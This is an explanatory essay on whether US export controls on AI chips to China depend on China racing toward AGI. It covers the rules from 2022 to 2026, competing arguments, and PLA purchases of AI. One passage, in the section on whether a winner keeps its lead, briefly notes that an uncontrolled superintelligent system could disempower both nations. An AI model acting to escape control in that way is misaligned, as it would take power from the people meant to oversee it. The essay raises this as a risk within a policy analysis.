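# Does the Case for AI Chip Export Controls Depend on China Racing Toward AGI?

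## What the chip controls cover and the reasons officially given for them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. Two administrations have since tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again. Officials at first defended the controls mainly by arguing that such chips strengthen China's armed forces and help the Chinese state watch its citizens. Later they spoke more of protecting American leadership in AI. In the wider debate, it has become more common to argue that the United States and China are racing to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and that the winner may gain a permanent advantage. Many specialists on China doubt that Beijing is in that race. They think it mainly wants to spread existing AI through industry, public services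 and daily life. If they are right, the case for the controls is weaker to the extent that it relied on the race.

### Chips, compute and AGI

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, and running one mostly means multiplying huge tables of those numbers together. An ordinary computer's main processor does this a few steps at a time. An AI chip such as the H200, from the American company Nvidia, does many thousands of the multiplications at once and draws the numbers from very fast memory beside the processor. A company's or country's compute, the amount of calculation it has available for AI, depends mainly on how many AI chips it can get and how good they are.

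Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers until it predicts its data well. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running together for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for its users. One answer takes little computing, but the total grows with every user and task, so a country that wanted AI in every factory and clinic would need a great many chips even if it never tried to build the world's most capable model.

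Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much more modest. Superintelligence ordinarily refers to something further off. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), AI developers usually use the word to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Since September 2026 the US government has used it differently, which makes its latest chip rule harder to understand.

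### How an American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of goods with technical thresholds that determine which products are controlled. For AI chips, the main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

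A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted country needs a licence, and its chance of getting one depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless there is a special reason to approve, while under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. Other restrictions depend on who the buyer is or how the goods will be used. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive US technology without a licence, and BIS has put both surveillance companies and military suppliers on it. End-use rules require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods when the exporter knows they will be used for a restricted purpose, such as building certain supercomputers.

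These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, because Nvidia has its best chips made in Taiwan. The "foreign direct product rule" therefore applies US law to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, which includes almost every advanced chip in the world.

### The first rules and Sullivan's speech

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser explained the thinking behind it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including microelectronics and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He argued that advances in computing were leading to discoveries in nearly every science, providing new sources of economic growth and driving military modernisation. On export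 controls, he said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep as large a lead as it could in advanced logic and memory chips.

Sullivan's argument does not depend on AGI. In his view, if a technology advances science, economic growth and weapons at once, every extra year of lead over a rival is worth having, whatever the rival plans to do with the technology.

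The rule BIS issued on 7 October 2022 had a much narrower official purpose. It required licences for exports to China of chips above a set speed, equipment for making advanced chips, and parts for supercomputers. BIS said China was using such technology to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of its "military decision making, planning, and logistics", and to "commit human rights abuses". BIS did not cite economic growth, which Sullivan had mentioned alongside military power. In an April 2023 speech, Sullivan also gave the narrower justification, calling the controls tailored measures based on straightforward national security concerns.

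Such statements are hard to weigh, because an agency gives the reasons it can best defend to courts, companies and allies, and these may not be all the reasons it has. The 2018 Act lists military threats among the proper grounds for controls, but it also treats American leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security, and as dependent on American companies being competitive in world markets. An official can use that passage to argue for withholding chips or for selling them.

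The first thresholds covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon got around them by slowing the data exchange and selling the resulting models, the A800 and H800, to China. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to cover smaller chips that buyers might otherwise have combined in large numbers, and extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries to make it harder to route chips through them. BIS still gave preventing military use and repression as the purpose, but in more detail than before, citing radar, jamming and signals intelligence for the first and facial recognition for the second.

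### The global licensing rule and the H20

By the end of the Biden administration, the controls extended well beyond China. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have had nearly free access to AI chips, most other countries a limited supply, and China and other arms-embargoed states none. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary for exporters, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while giving countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures access to the most advanced American models and the large clusters of chips used to train them. BIS also put controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the first time.

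The 2022 rule treated AI chips as parts for weapons and surveillance systems. By 2025 the emphasis had shifted to the dangers of the most capable models themselves. The risks listed by the Biden White House included help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In November 2024 an advisory commission to Congress had called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but BIS did not give AGI as the purpose of the 2025 rule.

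Most of the rule never applied. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement, but eighteen months passed without one.

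Meanwhile the administration reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. It calculates slowly, with a TPP of about 2,400, but reads its memory very fast, which makes it much better suited to inference than to training. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told its investors that the government's reason was the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government let the sales resume, and it later negotiated a share of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by saying that it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

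The H20 was the same chip in July as in April, but the reason officials put first had changed from a supercomputer that China might build to a market that the United States might keep. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in the same month as the reversal, does describe a race with rivals for global dominance, but one can believe in that race without thinking about AGI, because the Plan says the winner is the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", which sets the standards and reaps economic and military benefits.

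### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, with the US government taking a share of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. It moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips for data centres are too fast to qualify.

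The exporter must meet a long list of conditions as well:

- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to users in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
- Exports may not delay any American order, or take factory capacity away from chips of similar or higher grade for American users.
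- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the chips' performance there before they leave. It may test samples from each batch.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Existing bans on military end uses remain in force. The easing covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

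BIS based the rule on the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority" and on the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Its explanation does not mention human rights, and military use comes up only through the conditions. BIS wrote that the supply limits should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Sullivan wanted the largest lead the country could get, which is a far higher bar than these conditions, which guard against losing the lead altogether. "AI leadership" is flexible enough that officials have used it to explain both a near-total ban on advanced chips and the sale of hundreds of thousands of them.

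### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

From the start, the controls left a large gap by allowing Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips to rent the use of them abroad. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the cloud is not an export. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies using data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia to train AI models. Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres with Chinese AI companies as customers while the January 2025 rule was not being enforced.

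On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one site or across several linked ones, equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is a small fraction of what the largest training runs use. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

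The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule formally repeals most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on model weights. No later change to the chip rules had appeared by early December 2026.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to hinder companies from "countries of concern" in using American chips "to train advanced SI models". The licence requirement is broader. It depends on how much compute a data centre supplies, so a Chinese company that rents a thousand H200s would cross the threshold whether it used them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The requirement does not apply to systems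 for online retailers and social media companies because, as AsiaOne reports, the Commerce Department did not think that these pose the same national security threat. BIS therefore let at least one large commercial use of AI continue, but it did not exempt commercial AI in general.

Officials disagreed openly about how far the controls should go. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce was the only agency involved that had not favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible chip diversion. On his way to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that one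 side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and called both views acceptable. Because the government was so divided, a phrase in one rule is weak evidence of what the government as a whole wants the controls to achieve.

### What "Super Intelligence" means in the new rule

The November rule uses the terms "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" and advanced "SI models". A reader who didn't know the rule's background could easily take this wording as proof that the government saw itself in an AGI race and wanted to keep China from building a machine smarter than any human.

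On 22 September 2026, Trump announced that official documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces one term with the other. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the order, finds that it changed little in substance, because for now "super intelligence" covers exactly the systems that fall under the existing legal definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, such as a spam filter.

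Agencies have adopted the word unevenly, and Giella found in early December that some still wrote "AI". In federal documents from after 29 September 2026, "SI" should be read as "AI" unless the context shows otherwise. In earlier documents, and in what AI companies publish, "superintelligence" usually has its older and much stronger meaning.

On this reading, the November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced AI models on American chips. That aim is equally compatible with a fear of losing a race to AGI and a fear of better Chinese weapons or cyberattacks. CyberScoop connects the rule to worries about hacking and the design of bioweapons.

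Four reasons for keeping AI chips from China appear in the rules, the speeches and the debate around them. One, the AGI-race reason, is to stop China from reaching AGI first. BIS has not given this as the purpose of any of these rules. The others are to limit what AI can do for China's armed forces, to limit surveillance and other human rights abuses, and to preserve an economic advantage for the United States.

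## The argument that everything depends on a race to AGI

Whatever purpose BIS gives for the controls, many people on both sides of the debate think they are really about keeping China from reaching AGI first. Their argument has five premises:

1. Compute drives capability, so a country with more and better AI chips can build more capable models.
2. AGI or superintelligence is only a few years away.
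3. The first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage over all others.
4. Without the controls, China would get there first, or so close behind that an American lead would be worth little.
5. Withholding chips delays China long enough to matter.

The link between compute and capability is the least controversial of these. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas writes that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and that by 2030 a single leading model may need millions. In a Hudson Institute analysis, David Feith adds that compute determines how many experiments a company can run. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those from Huawei, China's main supplier, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

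The timing is far less certain. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many AI company leaders expect models to keep improving predictably with scale. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, but other researchers are more sceptical.

The lasting advantage is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means enough technological and general superiority to dominate the world completely. People in the policy debate often mean something less total, such as a permanent military or economic lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues starkly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

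### How the argument reached Washington

According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American officials in 2021 and 2022 at first worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI. Their concern then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that could misuse the technology and exploit being first to AGI. In 2022 Sullivan had officials work through how an AI arms race with China might unfold. The results are classified, but The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* says the scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI".

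In the same year the new head of BIS, Alan Estevez, began hearing from White House officials about the project. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast he had with two of them, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says the "real cause" of the October 2022 rule was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. One can believe that without believing in AGI, so the evidence doesn't establish that AGI was the rule's hidden purpose.

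AGI became a central concern only when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a month after the rule. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that spread among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate. By January 2025, President Biden's senior aides were saying privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning on AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives this goal as their reason for the export controls, including those issued in the administration's last days.

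Many of the people who promoted the race had something to gain from it. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for better evidence than the speaker's confidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. Companies that want to sell chips to China have commercial motives too.

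The Trump administration kept the word "race", but its officials disagreed about what it meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department helped write the November 2026 rule, spoke very differently that September. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter".

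Members of Congress use similar language without necessarily having AGI in mind. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reports that at a June event about export controls, Senator Jim Banks called the contest an economic, security and moral race. A person could agree with Banks and still think AGI is a fantasy. Bessent's own view left room for talks with China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November the Treasury secretary expected Washington and Beijing to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

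Even officials who helped design the controls did not base their case entirely on AGI. Chhabra, who later moved to the AI company Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that American hardware should not power Chinese data centres, "either to help them reach the frontier or to compete with U.S. companies". The frontier means the most capable models of the day. The second reason, competition with U.S. companies, is commercial and would hold even if AGI never came.

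### If AGI is not close, should the controls go?

Harithas and the Brookings commentary reach very different conclusions about the controls, but both judge them by their effect on a race to AGI. Harithas writes that the controls are meant to set China back while industrial policy speeds the United States toward AGI, and that American planners believe the first country to get there will found a "hundred-year dynasty". Brookings argues that the toughest controls made sense only while superintelligence seemed near, and that Trump was right to let Nvidia sell H200s because progress had levelled off. Transformer doubts that there is such a race, but agrees that the case for cutting off China's chips "starts to unravel" if AGI is not the finish line.

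The commentary, published on 26 February 2026, said that scaling had "hit a wall" and that leading models were becoming hard to tell apart, but its claim about progress was soon out of date. In April Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. AI systems later solved major problems in mathematics. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson (2026) interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI*, said in September that Americans took each such result as a possible sign that AGI was close. These results don't prove that superintelligence is a few years away, but they do rule out stalled progress as an argument for loosening the controls.

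The claim that the controls should be looser if superintelligence is not imminent has to be judged separately, and it has two weaknesses. The first is that it treats AGI as the only justification for strict controls. A model well short of AGI can still break into computer networks or help to design weapons, and the chips that run it still have military and economic value. Brookings considers such matters to some extent, mentioning lost American sales, the improvement of Chinese chips, and the H200 rule's conditions meant to prevent military use. But these are reasons to weigh costs against benefits, and they would be relevant to the decision no matter when AGI arrives.

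The argument has another weakness in the reverse case, where superintelligence is close. Brookings grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been close and had required top-grade chips that no other country had. This concession depends heavily on the condition about chips. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, most of them weaker. For a race to AGI, though, Harithas thinks the national total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory. China could probably already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps later ones of 300,000 to 500,000. This approach would fail only when a single model needs millions of chips.

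If Harithas is right, the controls would be less effective if AGI arrived very early, because China could still put together enough chips to compete for it. If AGI arrived later, the controls would have time to take effect, but China would also have time to build better chips of its own. So the announcement that AGI is closer than people thought makes the race more important without clearly strengthening the case for export controls.

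### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The most careful attempt to sort out these assumptions comes from a supporter of the controls. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the January 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask three questions, each with two possible answers. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", meaning very strong at some tasks, weak at others, and limited for at least a while? Are breakthroughs hard or easy for a rival to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later? The answers combine into eight worlds, and the advice on export controls differs between them.

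| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Advice on controls, or the nearest thing to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten as far as Washington can enforce, across the whole chip supply chain |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Export controls not mentioned; protect compute, model weights and key talent |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Nearly useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise a way to buy time |
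| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Export controls not mentioned; use a brief lead to block others or to build defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Still valuable for slowing China, but should not hinder American AI abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Export controls not mentioned; share AI with partners, keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |
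| 8 | No | Easy | No | Export controls not mentioned; make American and allied systems the world's default |

The details of Sullivan and Feldman's essay suggest keeping export controls even if China isn't racing, at least where superintelligence is possible. But they mention the controls by name only in the four worlds where China races. This can make Beijing's intentions seem decisive, and someone who thinks China mainly wants to apply AI could read the table as advice to drop the controls.

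If superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard, but China is not racing, the United States no longer needs a new Manhattan Project. It can develop AI at a steadier pace and hold back for the sake of safety, and its main problem becomes how to use its lead without frightening everyone else. But Sullivan and Feldman would still have it protect compute and stop China from buying the intellectual property of American AI companies that fail. "Protecting compute" could mean guarding data centres against theft and sabotage, withholding chips, or both.

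They also write that if the United States did reach superintelligence, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight". It could not build a chip industry that quickly, so it would have to start with the chips it already had. H200s that a Chinese company had bought to run customer service or read medical scans could go into a training cluster instead. In this scenario, there is a case for limiting chip sales to China even if it isn't racing now, because it might start later.

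The same precaution is harder to justify when catching up is easy, because an American lead would be short whatever China did. Sullivan and Feldman warn, however, that China might race in secret while seeming not to. If superintelligence is out of reach, no American triumph would prompt China to change course suddenly. If catching up is also hard and China is not racing, the United States has what they call a comfortable lead, and a government would need some other reason to impose strict controls.

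If China is racing, the essay's advice depends more on how hard it is to catch up than on whether superintelligence is possible. With superintelligence possible, the advice is to impose the tightest controls that Washington can enforce if catching up is hard. If catching up is easy, controls only buy some time, or do almost nothing if China has good chips of its own. Without superintelligence, controls are "valuable" if catching up is hard and possibly harmful if it is easy. Controls are therefore worthwhile with or without superintelligence when China is racing and catching up is hard. This is a direct counterexample to the Brookings conditional, and it comes from the essay that Brookings cites in support.

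Brookings also misreads the essay. It says Sullivan and Feldman argue for the tightest controls "given that China is racing at full speed", but they merely stipulate this for the first of their eight worlds, and elsewhere they say that China may take a middle path. The commentary also implies that superintelligence would be hard to imitate, while the essay treats this as a separate question and describes two worlds in which copying it is easy. Sullivan did strongly oppose the H200 decision, and told *The New York Times* that it was "nuts", but under the framework that opposition does not depend on certainty about Beijing's plans.

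It asks policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, but also to test each policy against the worst worlds, even improbable ones, and to ask which policies they could reverse. Chip controls look good on reversibility in one respect, because Washington can later grant a licence it has refused but can't recall chips that have been sold. They look worse if a refusal drives Chinese buyers to domestic chips permanently. The questions are also less independent than the table suggests. Sullivan and Feldman point out that tighter controls can make catching up harder, and that whether Beijing decides to race will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be.

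### Would the winner keep its lead?

The first of the eight worlds comes close to the full AGI-race argument, and it depends on an American lead being enormously valuable. Sheehan doubts that it would be. In Thompson's interview, Sheehan accepts that the United States and China are in a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each is afraid to slow down unless the other does. But Sheehan does not accept that a country crossing some threshold of superintelligence could then disable its rival's cyber and nuclear forces and subjugate it permanently. Sheehan says people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe.

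*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives some of their reasons. Even if AI let the United States destroy 95% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, the remaining 5% could still do terrible damage to the United States. Few leaders would take that risk without being certain of success, and AI can't give them that certainty. A cyberattack on the enemy's command network might not be enough either, since some states have systems designed to retaliate even when that network is down. The United States also did not use nuclear weapons to conquer the world when it was the only country that had them.

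This is a strong objection to the idea that a country could dominate through a single disarming blow, but it is weaker against the slower route described in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a small lead may grow quickly, because better models can be used to build still better ones. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes and build up an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they don't stop another country from growing much faster. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also raises the possibility of a new weapon that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. However, the first country to build superintelligence may not benefit from it. IAPS notes that if that country fails to control the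 system, it could disempower both the United States and China.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that AI develops continuously and on many fronts, with no finish line, and that rivals can and will copy each advance. Even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Graylin also reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. Mythos Preview seemed to give the United States a lead in cybersecurity, but OpenAI soon had a publicly available model that was about as good. Armed forces also don't benefit from a new model immediately. American military certification can take more than a year, and Graylin cites reports that planners of recent operations in Iran used a 20-month-old model.

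Anthropic, which favours tighter controls, agrees with part of this. It says that calling the contest a race wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which it thinks would be enough to set the rules for AI and deny Beijing first use of dangerous capabilities. This goal is much more modest than decisive strategic advantage and easier to defend, because a two-year lead can be useful even if it later disappears. Graylin similarly concedes that controls could provide time to prepare if the two countries came into direct conflict.

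The disagreement over the narrowing gap is sharper. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in overseas data centres and using distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On this view, the record so far reflects leaky controls, so it is weak evidence of what tight ones would do. Anthropic also expects the American advantage in compute to lead to an advantage in algorithms, as more chips allow more experiments and AI takes over more of the research.

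That reply explains why the gap could shrink under the controls, but it doesn't show that Washington can stop the leaks. The November rule on overseas data centres addresses one of them. Distillation is harder to stop by controlling hardware, although Anthropic argues that it too requires a minimum amount of compute. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the controls. Its most important claim, that a lead in compute will compound once AI does most AI research, is a forecast about conditions that did not exist when Chinese companies were closing the gap, so neither Graylin's figures nor Anthropic's can settle it.

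### Which premise carries the weight

The AGI-race argument depends less on China's intentions than people debating it tend to assume. It requires that China could follow closely enough to spoil an American lead, not that Beijing is racing today. China might do so even while focusing on applications, if it had the chips and the United States gave it a reason to hurry. Still, evidence that Beijing is not racing makes the danger less immediate, which reduces how much it is worth sacrificing to guard against it.

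The date of AGI affects how much a country would gain by reaching it first more than it affects whether chip controls can secure that gain. The AGI-race argument fails if superintelligence is impossible or very distant, and the controls then have to be justified by their other purposes. Even if superintelligence is close, that alone is not enough to support the argument, because a rival may already have enough chips to build it.

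The difficulty of catching up matters most, because two of the five premises depend on it. Being first brings a lasting advantage only if others cannot soon copy the result, and withholding chips causes a useful delay only if copying is hard without them. If Chinese companies can reproduce each American advance within a few months by distillation, theft or cleverer methods, chip controls would not keep China far behind, so even a total Chinese commitment to reaching AGI would be a weak reason for them. But if a shortage of compute can hold China back for years, there is a serious argument for the controls even if Beijing mostly wants AI for factories and hospitals.

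## Limiting China's military use of AI

Armed forces can already use AI models to pick ships out of satellite images, steer groups of drones or find a way into an enemy's network. The military case for the controls therefore requires only that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants to use AI and depends to some degree on American chips to do so, not that China is racing toward AGI.

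The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that ended sales of the A800, describes how advanced chips contribute to weapons. Supercomputers built from advanced chips do the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. AI models trained on such chips can help design and use weapons.

The PLA calls its goal "intelligentised warfare". According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters report on a congressional commission's findings, this means building AI into weapons, command systems, logistics and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China, as summarised by DefenseScoop (2025), also lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and information campaigns. PLA commanders also want AI because they distrust their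 own officers' judgement and hope that software will make up for it, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

### Military-civil fusion

Chinese policy aims to integrate the military with the civilian economy. If the PLA instead built its AI in its own laboratories, the United States could blacklist those laboratories and sell chips to everyone else. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, trace the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. "Military-civil fusion", which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made central to defence policy, also opens military contracts to civilian companies and universities so that the armed forces can draw on the whole economy. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, but its aims seem unchanged.

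Chinese law supports military-civil fusion. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the government requisition civilian resources. In 2023, BIS wrote that fusion had made it "much more challenging" for officials and exporters to identify sales that would serve only civilian purposes.

China has a policy of military-civil fusion, but that doesn't prove the policy is working. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of Beijing's procurement reforms as mixed, and state-owned companies still dominate the market for major weapons. The best public evidence on how much civilian AI reaches the PLA comes from the PLA's purchasing notices.

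### What the PLA tries to buy

*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. The researchers found 24 contracts covering 97 identifiable AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of the chips, and the researchers found no public orders for high-end Chinese ones. The PLA had bought through seven intermediaries, none of which was on an American blacklist. Probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export licence.

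Ninety-seven chips is very few, even allowing for secret purchases. The study is better evidence of how the PLA bought chips than of how many it had.

In 2025, McFaul and colleagues studied a broader market, collecting 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts ranged from language models to autonomous vehicles and data collection. At least 1,560 organisations won a contract, and the researchers examined the 338 that won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The United States had sanctioned very few of these newer suppliers.

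Civilian universities also won contracts. Beijing University of Technology won one for a prototype that helps swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together. The university was missing from a well-known Australian register of Chinese universities with defence links, so an exporter checking that register would have found no warning about it.

The sums were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a price, for a total of $535.5 million. The researchers relied on what the companies published about themselves, so they may have missed some state owners. The study shows that many civilian organisations supply the PLA, but not that they supply its most important systems.

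For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues worked from more than 9,000 requests for bids from the same two years. These requests describe the desired product in more detail than award notices do. PLA units asked for software to detect ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, suggest targets, create deepfakes and attack or defend networks. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The requests don't show whether the systems worked or whether anyone adopted them.

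### DeepSeek and Nvidia in military tenders

Since early 2025 the PLA has often asked for commercial language models by name. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen model (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

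McFaul and Bresnick describe some of these tenders in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. In another tender the model was to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range connected to DeepSeek and other large models, with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

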